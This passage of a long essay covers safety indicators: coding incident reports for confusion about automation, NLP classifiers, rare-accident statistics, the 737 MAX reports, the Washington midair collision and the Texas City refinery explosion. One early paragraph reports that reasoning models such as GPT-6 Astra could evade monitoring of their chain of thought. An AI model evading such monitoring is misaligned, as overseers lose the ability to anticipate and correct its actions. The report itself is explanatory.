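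Asking people whether they found an explanation helpful is a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict what the automation will do. A fluent explanation from the automation's maker could raise satisfaction scores without improving those predictions. It might even make them worse if people feel they understand the automation and so check it less, which would encourage automation bias.

Some AI systems write out their reasoning before they act, and overseers can read it for signs of what the system will do next. In its September 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that such models could evade its monitoring of this reasoning under adversarial conditions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company acknowledged a substantial decrease in how well the reasoning can be monitored. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026)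 suggests that the problem will grow as models become more capable.

### Whether any of this precedes accidents

There is almost no evidence that these measures predict accidents. Sarter and Woods did not follow their pilots to see whether those who failed the questions later had more incidents. The work on no-fault-found units is mostly about cost and repair. There is also no record comparing investigators' agreement, or the time they take to explain events, with later accidents. There are good reasons to think that pilots who can't predict what their aircraft will do are at greater risk, but none of these studies measured how much greater.

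The available evidence is a handful of accidents in which, in hindsight, an unexplained fault seems to have been a warning. The clearest in Mohrmann's paper is AirAsia flight 8501, an Airbus A320 that crashed in 2014. A unit that limits the rudder's movement had malfunctioned 23 times on that aircraft in the previous year. Investigators later traced the fault to a tiny crack in a soldered joint. On the last flight, the warning appeared four times. After the fourth, the captain reset two flight computers using their circuit breakers, a procedure Airbus did not list as permitted in flight. This disconnected the autopilot and removed some of the aircraft's protections, and the crew lost control. Investigators suspected that he had got the idea from an earlier repair on the ground, where the same reset had cleared the warning. The repair gave him a satisfying explanation of how to fix the fault,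 but that explanation did not hold in flight.

Counting repeated faults that had no established cause would have flagged this aircraft months before the crash. That is a good reason to log repeats separately, which takes little effort. But an airline can't set an alarm level from one crash. It would need to know how many other aircraft had the same fault 20 or more times in a year and kept flying safely, because they would set off the same alarm.

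## Reading incident reports for signs of confusion

Repeated faults like those on the AirAsia jet are fairly easy to count because mechanics log each one. Confusion about automation usually appears only in what pilots, nurses and engineers write after something has gone wrong. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) alone, which collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, received 65,656 in 2020, according to Jonk, de Vries and colleagues (2023) in *Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management*. An indicator based on wording has to turn such reports into a number that can be compared from year to year.

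### What the wording might reveal

The examples in this table are invented.

| Sign | Example | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the automation | "It levelled off and we never found out why" | The writer is new to the aircraft, or unusually frank |
| Uncertainty about its mode | "I thought it was still following the route" | A poor display |
| Recovery by switching it off | "Disconnected the autopilot and climbed" | That was the correct procedure |
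| Recovery by luck | "Fortunately the controller noticed" | The controller was there to notice |
| A stock conclusion | "Operator error. Operator retrained." | A busy investigator, or a form with few options |

The first four signs come from people who were present, and the fifth comes from whoever closed the case, so the fifth needs a separate count. A rise in "operator error" and "retrained" is weak evidence of whether operators are confused, but it may mean that investigators have stopped asking what the automation did. "Retrained", like "System reset", describes a remedy rather than a cause. InfoQ quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's view that a "human error" problem is really an organisational problem.

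A widening competence gap could make signs of surprise rarer. A pilot can be surprised by an autopilot only if they have some expectation of what it should do and are watching when it does something else. A fall in reports of confusion is therefore not by itself a good sign.

### Choosing and coding the reports

The first step is to decide which years and kinds of report to include, and what to exclude. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a useful model, started with 2,208 voluntary reports that pilots at one European airline submitted between 2002 and the summer of 2019. It excluded 464, including 278 that were incomplete or misfiled, 113 about other people's mistakes and 25 duplicates, which left 1,744. But it used only reports that the airline had classified as "pilot error". If the airline had classified a baffling autopilot fault as a technical problem,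 the study would have missed the pilots' confusion.

The next step is to write a coding guide that defines each category, gives examples and explains how to code borderline cases. The researchers first tried theirs on 200 reports. They started with a scheme from military accident investigation but dropped its categories for supervision and organisation, which did not suit pilots' reports. The final guide had 13 categories for what the pilot did wrong and 61 for the conditions behind it.

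A guide to identifying confusion about automation in incident reports needs exclusions. In one report, a pilot wrote "I cannot explain why" about telling the ground crew that he had set the parking brake when he hadn't. A search for expressions of confusion would find this report, although automation hadn't confused him. The guide might therefore require the writer to say that the automation did something unexpected or that they misread what it was doing. Surprise at the weather, other traffic or one's own mistake would not count.

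Two people then code a sample separately. In the European study, a second coder worked through a random 10% of the reports, and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was very high at 0.95. Both coders worked in an airline safety department and had settled 14 borderline reports together beforehand, so the figure shows that similarly trained people can apply the guide consistently, but outsiders might read the reports differently.

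A 10% sample can also be too small to measure agreement on a rare category. If puzzlement appears in 3% of 400 reports, a sample of 40 will contain about one such report. The second coder should read every report that the first marked as showing puzzlement, plus a large random sample of the rest, without knowing which are which.

Coders who expect confusion to rise may read it into the later reports. Shuffling the reports and removing their dates makes this less likely, though a mention of a new aircraft or a recent accident may still reveal the year.

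### Handing the coding to a program

Once people have coded enough reports, a program can learn to code reports the same way. Its makers train it on most of the coded reports and test it on the rest, because a program can do well on reports it has already seen by picking up incidental details of phrasing.

Abedin, Ng and Khan (2014), in *Cause Identification from Aviation Safety Incident Reports*, describe an early attempt to build a program that finds which of 14 factors influenced an incident. The factors include "Unexpected" (something sudden and surprising) and "Proficiency" (inexperience or lack of training). They labelled 1,333 ASRS reports by hand. Their best program had an F1 score of about 54%, where 100% is perfect. F1 combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds.

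Jonk and colleagues used a newer kind of language model and far more data. Their first classifier, trained on about 50,000 ASRS reports, assigned 12 human-factors labels, including "Confusion". On held-out reports, it got the complete set of labels right only 20% of the time. A second classifier, trained on about 150,000 Canadian reports, assigned event types such as bird strikes and got the complete set right 70% of the time. The human-factors task was harder partly because each report tended to have more labels. The team also suspects that the NASA analysts who labelled the reports often disagreed, in which case no program could match them reliably. For an organisation that only wants to track confusion, the score for that one label is more useful, since it could be much better or worse than the overall figure.

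Research up to 2024 gave similarly mixed results. *Applications of natural language processing in aviation safety* (Nanyonga, Joiner and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 papers, more than half of which used ASRS reports. In one paper, a program given no labelled examples matched the main cause with 44% accuracy. In another, a language model correctly answered about 70% of questions about reports.

Large language models can also follow a coding guide directly, with few or no examples. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (Nanyonga, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) tested a small model on 300 accident narratives from the NTSB, the American accident investigator. The model had to list the hazards, human factors and other concepts in each narrative and identify which led to which. Its best F1 was 32% for the concepts and 7% for the links between them. A somewhat larger model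 reached 51% and 35% on 35 of the narratives. Both models are small by the standards of 2026, so the scores don't show what the strongest models can do, but they suggest that finding a mention of confusion is much easier than establishing that the confusion caused something.

The same team asked the model to quote its evidence. With the prompts that found concepts best, 59% of the quotations appeared word for word in the narrative. Checking quotations automatically takes little effort and catches some invented ones, but a real quotation may still fail to support the label. The researchers also mention an earlier project that reported accuracy above 95%, but it counted only whether the items its programs produced were correct. A program can score well on that measure while missing most of the reports that describe confusion.

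Even a fairly good classifier can blur a trend. Suppose it catches 80% of puzzled reports and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 3% of reports are really puzzled, it will flag 7.25% of all reports, and about two thirds of those will be mistakes. If the true share rises by half, to 4.5%, the flagged share rises only to about 8.4%. An analyst can correct for this:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

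The correction works only while the error rates stay the same. If a change in writing style raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6.5%, the corrected figure would rise from 3% to 4.9% even if people were no more confused than before. People therefore need to code a fresh sample every year to re-measure the error rates. If a language model codes the reports, the organisation should also fix the model's version and instructions, and rescore the old reports whenever either changes.

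### Letting topics emerge

Topic modelling needs no coding guide, because the program looks for words that tend to occur in the same reports. In the usual method, the analyst first chooses the number of topics. The program then finds that many lists of words, with a probability for each word, so that mixtures of the lists match the words in the reports as closely as possible. One report might be 70% about landing gear and 30% about crosswinds. The program doesn't name the topics, so a person reads the most probable words in each and decides what they have in common.

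Jonk and colleagues chose to extract 40 topics from 54,410 NTSB reports. For 32 of the topics, an analyst could recognise a single idea from the top ten words. One topic, about landing incidents, included "runway", "tailwind" and "touchdown". The researchers acknowledge that these interpretations are quite subjective.

Topic models are good for finding a subject that nobody thought to put in the guide, such as a cluster of reports about one new autopilot mode. They are probably poor at tracking confusion, because people express it in ordinary words that could appear in any report. The topics may also shift each time an analyst refits the model, so a rise in "topic 17" is meaningful only if the topic itself hasn't changed.

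### A count that doubles while the share barely moves

An imaginary airline's coders find puzzlement about automation in 12 of 400 reports one year and in 27 of 600 the next. The count has more than doubled, but the share has gone only from 3.0% to 4.5%. To see whether chance could explain the difference, divide it by its standard error:

z = (p₂ − p₁) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of reports, and p is the share for both years combined, 39 in 1,000. The result is 0.015 ÷ 0.0125, or about 1.2. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up about 23% of the time. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 3.9. For an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 3.0% to 4.5%, the airline would need about 2,500 reports each year.

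The airline should also divide by exposure, the amount of flying in which an event could have happened. If it made 100,000 flights in each year, puzzled reports rose from 12 to 27 per 100,000 flights, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time. But the total number of reports also rose by half, so crews may have had more trouble in general, or the same amount of trouble but more willingness to report it. If the number of flights had also risen by half, the rate would have gone from 12 to only 18 per 100,000, which chance could again explain. Publishing both the share of reports and the rate per flight at least lets readers see which one changed.

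A control chart of the share of reports that show confusion can stop managers from reacting to every small fluctuation, but it will be slow to detect a real increase. With 150 reports a quarter and a long-run share of 3%, the usual upper limit of three standard deviations above the mean is 7.2%. Crossing it would take 11 such reports in a quarter, compared with the normal four or five. If the true share rose to 4.5%, each quarter would have about one chance in 13 of crossing the limit, so the airline would wait just over three years for a signal on average.

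### What people leave out, and what forms put in

Voluntary reports contain only what people chose to write down. In the European study, errors of judgement and decision-making accounted for fewer than 9% of the reports, and only four of the 1,744 were about failing to put tasks in the right order. Pilots probably make such errors more often than they report them. In an earlier survey that the researchers cite, pilots said they were rather unlikely to report bad operational decisions. Someone who misunderstood the automation and then chose badly may be especially reluctant to report it.

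Confidential reports also mentioned more underlying conditions, such as fatigue or distraction, averaging 1.76 per report compared with 1.22 in the others. The researchers conclude that confidentiality draws out more information. That is plausible, but the pilots chose which reports to make confidential. Routine rule-breaking was more common in the confidential group, and reports of rule-breaking mentioned more conditions. Whatever the explanation, the share of reports that are confidential affects the trend. If that share rose from 40% to 60% and nothing else changed, the average number of conditions per report would rise by about 7%.

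A campaign for open reporting can produce a burst of reports of confusion just as safety improves, and people can stop submitting such reports after seeing a colleague punished. If a new template asks "Did the automation behave unexpectedly?", many more people will mention surprise than did on a blank page. An organisation can estimate this increase by using the old and new forms side by side for a few months.

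AI writing tools are a newer problem. Abedin and colleagues describe ASRS reports as informal and full of spelling mistakes and abbreviations. If a tool changes "no idea what it was doing" to "the crew observed an uncommanded mode change", the coder can no longer see the confusion. The tool may also add stock phrases describing confusion the writer never felt. The safest course is to keep and code the writer's original notes or dictation.

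### Automation in software incident reports

A keyword search can exclude most incident reports before coding begins. For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) searched more than 10,000 reports in her VOID database for terms such as "automated", "load balancer" and "self-healing". The search returned 459, and she kept 189 for coding. The codes recorded whether automation had detected the problem, contributed to it, hindered the repair or helped to solve it, and whether people had to step in.

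People had to intervene in 75% of these incidents. With 189 reports, the margin of error gives a range of about 69% to 81%, but which incidents get reported matters more. Companies seldom have a reason to publish anything when automation fixes a fault by itself. InfoQ notes that near misses are also scarce in VOID, partly because companies don't formally review them and may worry about their image. The 75% figure therefore doesn't measure how often automation needs human help in general.

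Nash also concluded that automation plays several roles in incidents and sometimes makes them unexpectedly worse. The reports are good evidence of this, but they don't show whether engineers are becoming less able to deal with it. To find out, researchers would have to compare reports from different years using the same codes and allow for changes in what companies publish.

### Classifying past reports and forecasting accidents

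All the accuracy figures above measure how well a program sorts or searches texts about past events. A classifier could agree perfectly with human coders and still not help predict where the next accident will be. Nanyonga and colleagues, in their 2025 review, call language processing a stepping stone towards predictive safety, but the results they highlight are faster processing, better categorisation and the discovery of themes. The researchers in the European study could not look for a trend because the airline had removed the dates to protect the pilots.

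A forecasting study would need to score reports up to a fixed date, rank airlines or aircraft types by the wording, and then count their accidents over the following years. It would also have to show that the wording predicted more than the number of reports did. None of the studies described here did this.

### The reports between the two 737 MAX crashes

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes are a small test of what reading pilots' reports might have achieved. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. According to the Greenfield Recorder, faulty sensor readings on both flights triggered MCAS, an automatic system that pushes the nose down. Between the crashes, American pilots sent NASA several reports about the aircraft.

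*Pilots have reported issues in US with new Boeing jet* (Koenig and Sisak, 2019) describes two reports that at first look like a warning. A captain and a co-pilot each wrote that the nose had dropped sharply just after their crew engaged the autopilot. Both crews disconnected it and recovered. The co-pilot wrote that they "can't think of any reason the aircraft would pitch nose down so aggressively." Someone coding the reports would have marked both surprise and recovery by switching off the automation.

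However, the reports did not describe the fault that caused the crashes. The nose dropped on these flights while the autopilot was on, but the Senate Commerce Committee explains that MCAS worked only with the autopilot off and the flaps retracted. The captain's best guess was that a passing weather system had disturbed the airspeed.

The two accounts may not be independent, because they could describe the same flight. In the captain's report, the co-pilot called out "descending" just before an automatic ground warning. The co-pilot's report, which the Fort Worth Star-Telegram quotes, has the same call at the same point. The anonymised records don't show whether both reports are about one flight.

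Publicity influenced what pilots reported. The captain wrote that the crew were reporting the event because of the "concerns with the MAX 8 nose down stuff", and reports about the aircraft increased after the first crash, according to Quartz's *The FAA sees no problems in how it okayed Boeing's 737 Max*. Readers' expectations also influenced what they found in the reports. The Dallas Morning News, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), found at least five complaints that it described as being about the mechanism suspected in the Lion Air crash. The Star-Telegram found three. The FAA's acting chief told lawmakers that none of the 24 reports associated with the aircraft related to MCAS. Fixing the set of reports in advance and writing down what counted as a relevant report would have removed much of this disagreement.

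Another complaint, about the flight manual, was more relevant. CNN's *Pilots complained about the 737 Max in a federal database* (2019) quotes a pilot who calls the manual "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient". In a report quoted by Gruber (2019), the writer objects that the manual left out an entire system. The omission left a real gap in what pilots knew, and the acting FAA chief said that to his knowledge the manuals had contained no specific instruction on MCAS. But the writer had learned of the omission from a notice saying that the description would soon be added, so the people who issued the notice already knew about it.

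The absence of reported problems elsewhere was weak evidence of safety. American Airlines told CNN that its MAX fleet had made nearly 18,000 flights without a similar sensor problem in manual flight. Even with no events in that many flights, the true rate could be as high as about one in 6,000.

The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight encountered the fault. According to the NTSB, they worked through three emergency checklists, including the one for a runaway stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS moves), and finished the flight trimming by hand. The captain then told an engineer about two alerts for disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings and a warning light. That report did not mention the stabiliser or express any surprise, so a program searching for puzzlement would probably have missed it, even though it was the most important report.

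A clearer warning came from a risk analysis in which the FAA projected that MCAS could cause 15 more crashes (Polek, 2019, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*). The agency had concluded that 99 of 100 crews could respond successfully within 10 seconds. Airlines could have tested that figure by giving unwarned crews the same fault in a simulator.

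## What aviation shows about incidents that precede accidents

The reports made between the two 737 MAX crashes concern a single aircraft type. To find out whether a particular kind of incident usually comes before accidents, researchers have to compare many airlines over many years. Airliners crash so rarely that even a strong link is hard to detect.

### How many accidents a proof takes

Suppose an airline has made n flights without an accident. If the chance of an accident on each flight is p, the chance of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So the 95% upper bound on the airline's accident rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

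An airline that makes 200,000 flights a year and has had no accident for 15 years can claim a rate below about one in a million flights. It can't tell whether the true rate is one in two million or one in 50 million. If the rate worsened from one in 50 million to one in two million, the airline would still wait ten years on average for an accident.

Comparing groups of airlines is not much easier. Suppose a regulator uses some indicator to flag airlines that do half of all the flying, and these airlines really do have twice the accident rate of the others. If a and b are the numbers of accidents in the two groups, the logarithm of their ratio has a standard error of √(1/a + 1/b). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the regulator needs

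ln 2 ÷ √(1/a + 1/b) = 1.96 + 0.84

If flagged airlines have twice the accident rate of unflagged ones, the comparison requires about 73 accidents, roughly 49 among the flagged airlines and 24 among the rest. If the unflagged airlines have one accident in every two million flights, each group has to make nearly 50 million flights to reach those numbers.

Testing a weaker indicator takes far more accidents. If the flagged airlines' accident rate is only 50% higher than that of other airlines, the regulator needs about 200 accidents. If their rate is double but they do only a tenth of the flying, it needs about 110. The regulator must also choose the indicator in advance, because someone who tries ten independent, useless indicators has about a 40% chance that at least one will pass the test.

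Because serious accidents are rare, researchers also count milder events as accidents. Peter Madsen, who studies organisations at Brigham Young University, analysed 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, the 915 accidents in his data ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart striking a plane. That is enough for statistical analysis, but an indicator that predicts minor collisions may not predict crashes.

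### Whether incidents and accidents share causes

Oster and Zorn (1989), in *Incident Data and Aviation Safety*, set two conditions for incident data to be useful as a warning. Incidents have to be correlated with accidents, and changes in incidents have to reveal a problem before the accident figures do. They examined air traffic controllers' errors, pilots' deviations and near midair collisions as possible indicators of the risk of midair collision.

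Near-miss counts, like reports of confusion, also depend on who reports and who counts. The Cato Institute, a think tank, gives several examples from American records. Reported near misses fell to 231 in 1972, when an immunity provision expired. They fell in 1981 and 1982, possibly because the firing of striking controllers left fewer people to handle reports. The apparent rise in 1985 and 1986 may have come from a new monitoring system. Sources inside the FAA admitted that the count was highly sensitive to attention from the media and Congress. Comparing these counts with collisions over the same years would partly measure changes in the reporting system.

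Madsen's study of the 133 airlines offers indirect evidence that incidents and accidents share causes. He found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. Each 10% deviation from the target, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. He found the same pattern when he repeated the analysis with 5,829 incidents recorded by the FAA.

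If being close to a financial target raises the risk of both incidents and accidents, the two share at least one cause. But a shared cause isn't enough to make incidents an early warning, because both could rise in the same month, leaving the airline no time to act.

### When learning hides the warning

Airlines may also respond to their incidents, and a good response can remove the correlation between incidents and later accidents. Suppose airline A has 40 serious incidents in a year and airline B has 20, because A's flying is twice as hazardous. A notices and halves the hazard. The next year, the two airlines have the same accident rate, so an analyst who compares the first year's incidents with the second year's accidents finds no link, even though the incidents correctly warned A of the hazard. If A had cut the hazard by three quarters, it would have had fewer accidents than B despite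 having had more incidents the year before.

Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied this learning directly in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), using data on 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. They used a fixed-effects Poisson regression, a method designed for counts of rare events. The fixed effects compare each airline with its own record at other times, so permanent differences between airlines don't distort the result.

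Airlines became safer after accidents, both their own and other airlines'. They also became safer after obviously dangerous near-misses, but not after those without a clear warning of significant danger. According to Georgetown University, where two of the researchers work, the near-miss also had to belong to a recognised category for safety to improve. Madsen's explanation is that people naturally see a near-miss as a success rather than a sign that something is wrong.

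This is fairly good evidence about learning, although part of any improvement after a bad year may be luck returning to normal. The evidence doesn't settle whether incidents predict accidents. The lack of improvement after the less obvious near-misses could mean that those near-misses revealed no change in risk and airlines ignored them. It could also mean that the risk was rising and airlines did just enough to offset it.

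To separate how well incidents predict accidents from how much it learns from them, an airline would have to record what it changed after each incident and when. The fairest test of prediction would use incidents that led to no change. These may be quite common among indicators of a competence gap, because the danger isn't obvious when a pilot is briefly confused about the autopilot but lands normally.

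### Automation in accidents and on ordinary flights

*Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013) is the broadest review of how crews handle automation. The working group brought together the FAA, manufacturers, airlines and researchers, including Sarter and Woods. It coded 26 accidents, 20 major incidents and 734 reports that pilots and others had sent to NASA's reporting system. It also had data from 9,155 ordinary flights on which trained observers in the cockpit recorded threats and errors.

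The group found that investigators had identified an error in flying by hand in over 60% of the accidents. In more than half, the pilots were out of the loop, and in about a quarter they were overconfident in the automation. The handling errors tended to occur with inadequate training, a poor understanding of the automation, and difficulty in taking over from it. This pattern fits a competence gap well, but the group had selected accidents related to managing the flight path, so it would be expected to find many handling errors. It warned that its percentages do not represent how often these problems occur.

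Even for accidents in general, a figure of 60% wouldn't show that handling errors predict accidents. That depends on how common the errors are on safe flights. If a share f of safe flights includes one, the risk on a flight with an error, relative to a flight without one, is approximately

(0.6 ÷ f) ÷ (0.4 ÷ (1 − f))

The values of f below are only illustrations.

| Safe flights with a handling error | Accident risk with an error, relative to without |
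|---|---|
| 5% | 28.5 times |
| 20% | 6 times |
| 60% | the same |
| 80% | 0.4 times |

The accident figure alone therefore cannot show whether handling errors are a powerful warning or no warning at all. The comparison also depends on how errors are defined. The observers' category includes a missed taxiway or a wrong flap setting as well as losing control of the aircraft's speed, and a broader category will be more common on safe flights.

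Pilot error in general has the same problem. An FAA research presentation lists it as a primary factor in 66–75% of accidents, but according to Madsen, studies show that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. The definitions differ, so the two figures shouldn't be compared as a ratio, but the first figure alone clearly doesn't show that pilot error predicts accidents.

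The working group did have a figure for equipment malfunctions on ordinary flights. Observers recorded a malfunction on 20% of them, while investigators identified one as a factor in 15% of the accidents. This difference doesn't show that malfunctions make flying safer, because 15% is only four of the 26 accidents, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 4% to 35%. Investigators also counted only malfunctions they judged to have contributed to an accident, while observers recorded any they saw.

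Malfunctions appeared in more than half of the major incidents, and the group describes these as cases in which the pilots successfully dealt with the problem. Serious incidents can therefore include many good recoveries, and an airline that treats every incident as a sign of declining competence may be misreading evidence that its pilots are competent.

More sophisticated statistics can't make up for missing data on safe flights. Baugh (2020), in *Predicting General Aviation Accidents Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, used 26,387 American accidents from 1998 to 2018 in general aviation, which includes most private flying. The preferred model misclassified 9.8% of cases and scored 0.945, where 0.5 is chance. It distinguishes fatal and severe accidents from milder ones, but it can't estimate whether a flight will have an accident, because every flight in the data had ended in one. The model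 also relies on accident narratives, in which one of the most important topics was medical, perhaps partly because investigators write more about a pilot's health after a fatal crash.

The working group concluded that the frequency or type of incidents doesn't always predict accidents. Its data did not support the "iceberg" model as people typically use it. In that model, many minor events lie beneath each accident, so counting them shows how likely an accident is. The group allowed that the model may hold for all events taken together, but not for each particular kind.

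Different errors have different safeguards. Controllers watching radar may catch an aircraft that strays sideways, for example, but other safeguards protect against errors in height or speed. A hundred sideways deviations may therefore indicate less danger than ten of another kind. The FAA Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Recommendation 16-10* took up the group's work, but it concerns airlines' philosophy, policy and procedures for managing the flight path, not the prediction of accidents.

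### What flight-data monitoring can and can't catch

Airlines can collect the missing information about safe flights through flight-data monitoring. They download the data their aircraft record in routine service, then search it for exceedances, such as flying too fast with the flaps extended. In the United States, an industry and government programme called ASIAS pools the results. By 2024 it had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines, according to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). It can draw on aircraft data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million.

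With so many flights, analysts can calculate how often an event occurs and compare airports or airlines fairly. Deciding whether an exceedance is a bad sign can still be difficult, as the working group's figures on unstabilised approaches show. An approach is unstabilised if the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high shortly before landing, and the usual advice is to abandon the landing and go around.

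Of the unstabilised approaches that observers saw, 87% ended in a landing within all limits. Another 10% ended in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly long. In the remaining 3%, the crew went around, and 98% of those go-arounds exceeded a limit. An airline that ranked its crews by how often they exceeded limits would therefore penalise those who went around as advised.

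The many safe landings don't show that continuing an unstabilised approach is harmless. If, for illustration, the 9,155 flights had included 300 unstabilised approaches without an accident, the rule of three would still allow an accident risk of up to 1% per approach, which no airline would accept.

The go-around figure may be a better indicator of competence than the number of unstabilised approaches. Several pilots and instructors told the group that going around with all engines working is very challenging, because the aircraft is light, has a lot of power and may have to level off soon. If nearly every crew that attempts the manoeuvre exceeds a limit, an airline has good reason to practise it, whether or not the exceedances predict crashes.

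Recorders also capture what happened better than why it happened. They can show that a crew disconnected the autopilot, but not whether the pilots wanted practice or did not understand what the autopilot was doing. To find out, an airline would have to interview the pilots, get a report from them, or test them in a simulator without automation.

### Close encounters before the Washington collision

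On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The probable cause given in the NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway approach, its failure to review routes and available data regularly, and the air traffic system's overreliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. Automation was not the main issue, but the collision is relevant here because data on the danger had existed for years and nobody had acted on them effectively.

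After the collision, ASIAS analysts searched radar records of 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. The number of close encounters between airliners and helicopters depended heavily on the definition of "close".

| Sideways distance | Height difference | Encounters | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile | Under 400 feet | 15,214 | 390 |
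| Under 600 feet | Under 400 feet | 210 | 5.4 |
| Under 1,500 feet | Under 200 feet | 85 | 2.2 |

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy released the largest figure six weeks after the collision, FlightGlobal reported. It is the hardest to interpret because many of those aircraft may have passed safely with each other in sight. The 85 closest encounters, about one in every 11,000 operations, are more worrying.

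None of the 85 encounters ended in a collision, but three years without one couldn't show that the arrangement was safe. If the encounters were all equally risky, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on collision risk at about 3.5% per encounter. At 26 encounters a year, a risk that high would mean nearly one collision a year.

The more familiar indicators were misleading or barely changed. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets dangerously close. Near the airport, the system issued these instructions 13.9 times per 10,000 flights between February 2020 and February 2025, compared with 21.7 nationally. But it suppresses them below 900 feet, and the helicopters near the runway were supposed to stay below 200 feet. The airport's low alert rate was therefore a poor measure of the danger over the riskiest stretch of river.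 The system also gives milder traffic alerts at lower heights, but about half of the airliners using the airport were not set up to record them for monitoring.

Written reports were easy to overlook. Airline pilots filed 16,116 reports related to the airport between February 2020 and October 2024, and 85 of them, about 0.5%, concerned close calls with helicopters. (The number of closest encounters was also 85, by coincidence.) The Army's near-miss system held no reports from the area, although military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the collision.

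The Army would have learned more from position data. In those 13 months, 260 of the 523 helicopter flights on the part of the route where the collision happened exceeded the height limit at least once. The Army had no programme to monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety. An official testified that Defense Department policy required one but that nobody had funded it.

No single organisation had complete information about the collision risk. PSA had not identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport, and neither the main pilots' union nor the controllers' union knew of one from safety data. The FAA had two systems that could measure the distance between aircraft, but nobody routinely combined the results. In 2022 the agency introduced a process for examining patterns in such data, but stopped it after three months to revise it. *Midair Collision Involving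 US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) adds that there was no standard definition of a close encounter, and that early and later estimates of their number conflicted.

It is easier to find a warning after an accident than before. The analysts who counted the encounters already knew which airport to search and which combination of aircraft to look for. Someone looking for danger in 2023 would have had to choose among hundreds of airports and many kinds of event. Without figures from other airports with helicopter routes, nobody can tell whether 85 encounters was unusually high.

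The FAA didn't need to settle that question to examine this route, however. A helicopter flying at 200 feet along the east bank of the river would pass about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal glidepath to runway 33. The chart set no lateral boundary, so a helicopter could fly farther from the bank, where the gap would be even smaller. A few reports of close calls could have led someone to measure that gap, and its size would have been a good reason to move the route even if close encounters in general predict collisions poorly.

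The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define "close encounter" objectively and publish a database of encounters and their locations. Such a database could also show how many places have as many close encounters as Washington did without ever having a collision.

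## What process plants and other industries show about prediction

A refinery can have hundreds of leaks a year, so researchers who study process plants have more events to analyze than those who study airline crashes. They still have to show that the events they count are related to explosions. Before its explosion in 2005, the Texas City refinery counted both injuries and leaks, but it based bonuses on injuries, which were less relevant to the risk of an explosion.

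### Two safety records at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a 52-metre tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The liquid overflowed into a pipe at the top, relief valves opened, and the liquid shot out of a vent stack. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors in and around nearby trailers.

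In *Preventing major hazard accidents through barrier performance monitoring*, Peter Schmitz (2021), a safety researcher at the Dutch ammonia producer OCI Nitrogen, reconstructed what the control room operator could have known. He reports that the procedure called for filling the bottom of the tower to 50% on the level gauge, but the night shift had filled it to 100%. The day-shift operator believed he had been told to keep the outlet valve shut. The gauge had a limited range and gave misleading readings once the liquid was hot. One high-level alarm was set at 72%, but it meant little to people who intended to fill the tower past that level. A second, independent alarm at 78% never went off. More practice at controlling the tower would have helped only if it had taught the operator to distrust the gauge.

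The refinery's injury record showed no sign of trouble. According to *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009), the site's recordable injury rate was a third of the industry average and had improved so much in 2004 that BP paid the whole workforce an extra bonus. Three people had died at the site that year, two of them in process-related accidents, but the injury rate excluded deaths.

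Most injuries at a plant come from causes such as falls and vehicles, so a company that manages personal safety well can have few injuries even if it manages its flammable liquids badly. Losses of containment, such as spills and leaks, are more closely related to the hazard that caused the Texas City explosion. The plant had 399 of them in 2002 and 607 in 2004. If they occur independently, that increase is more than six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, although better reporting could account for part of it.

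BP recorded the leaks but didn't tie anyone's pay to them. For most of the workforce, cost-cutting determined half of the bonus, and safety, measured by injuries, determined a tenth. The independent panel that reviewed BP's American refineries afterwards recommended a combined count of fires, explosions, hazardous releases and process-related injuries. The panel had to define even a fire carefully, counting a shorted 120-volt switch but not a fire in an office rubbish bin.

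The leak count would have been a good reason to inspect the refinery. It is much weaker evidence about the operators' competence, because a corroded pipe leaks no matter how skilled they are.

### Pairing two measures for each safeguard

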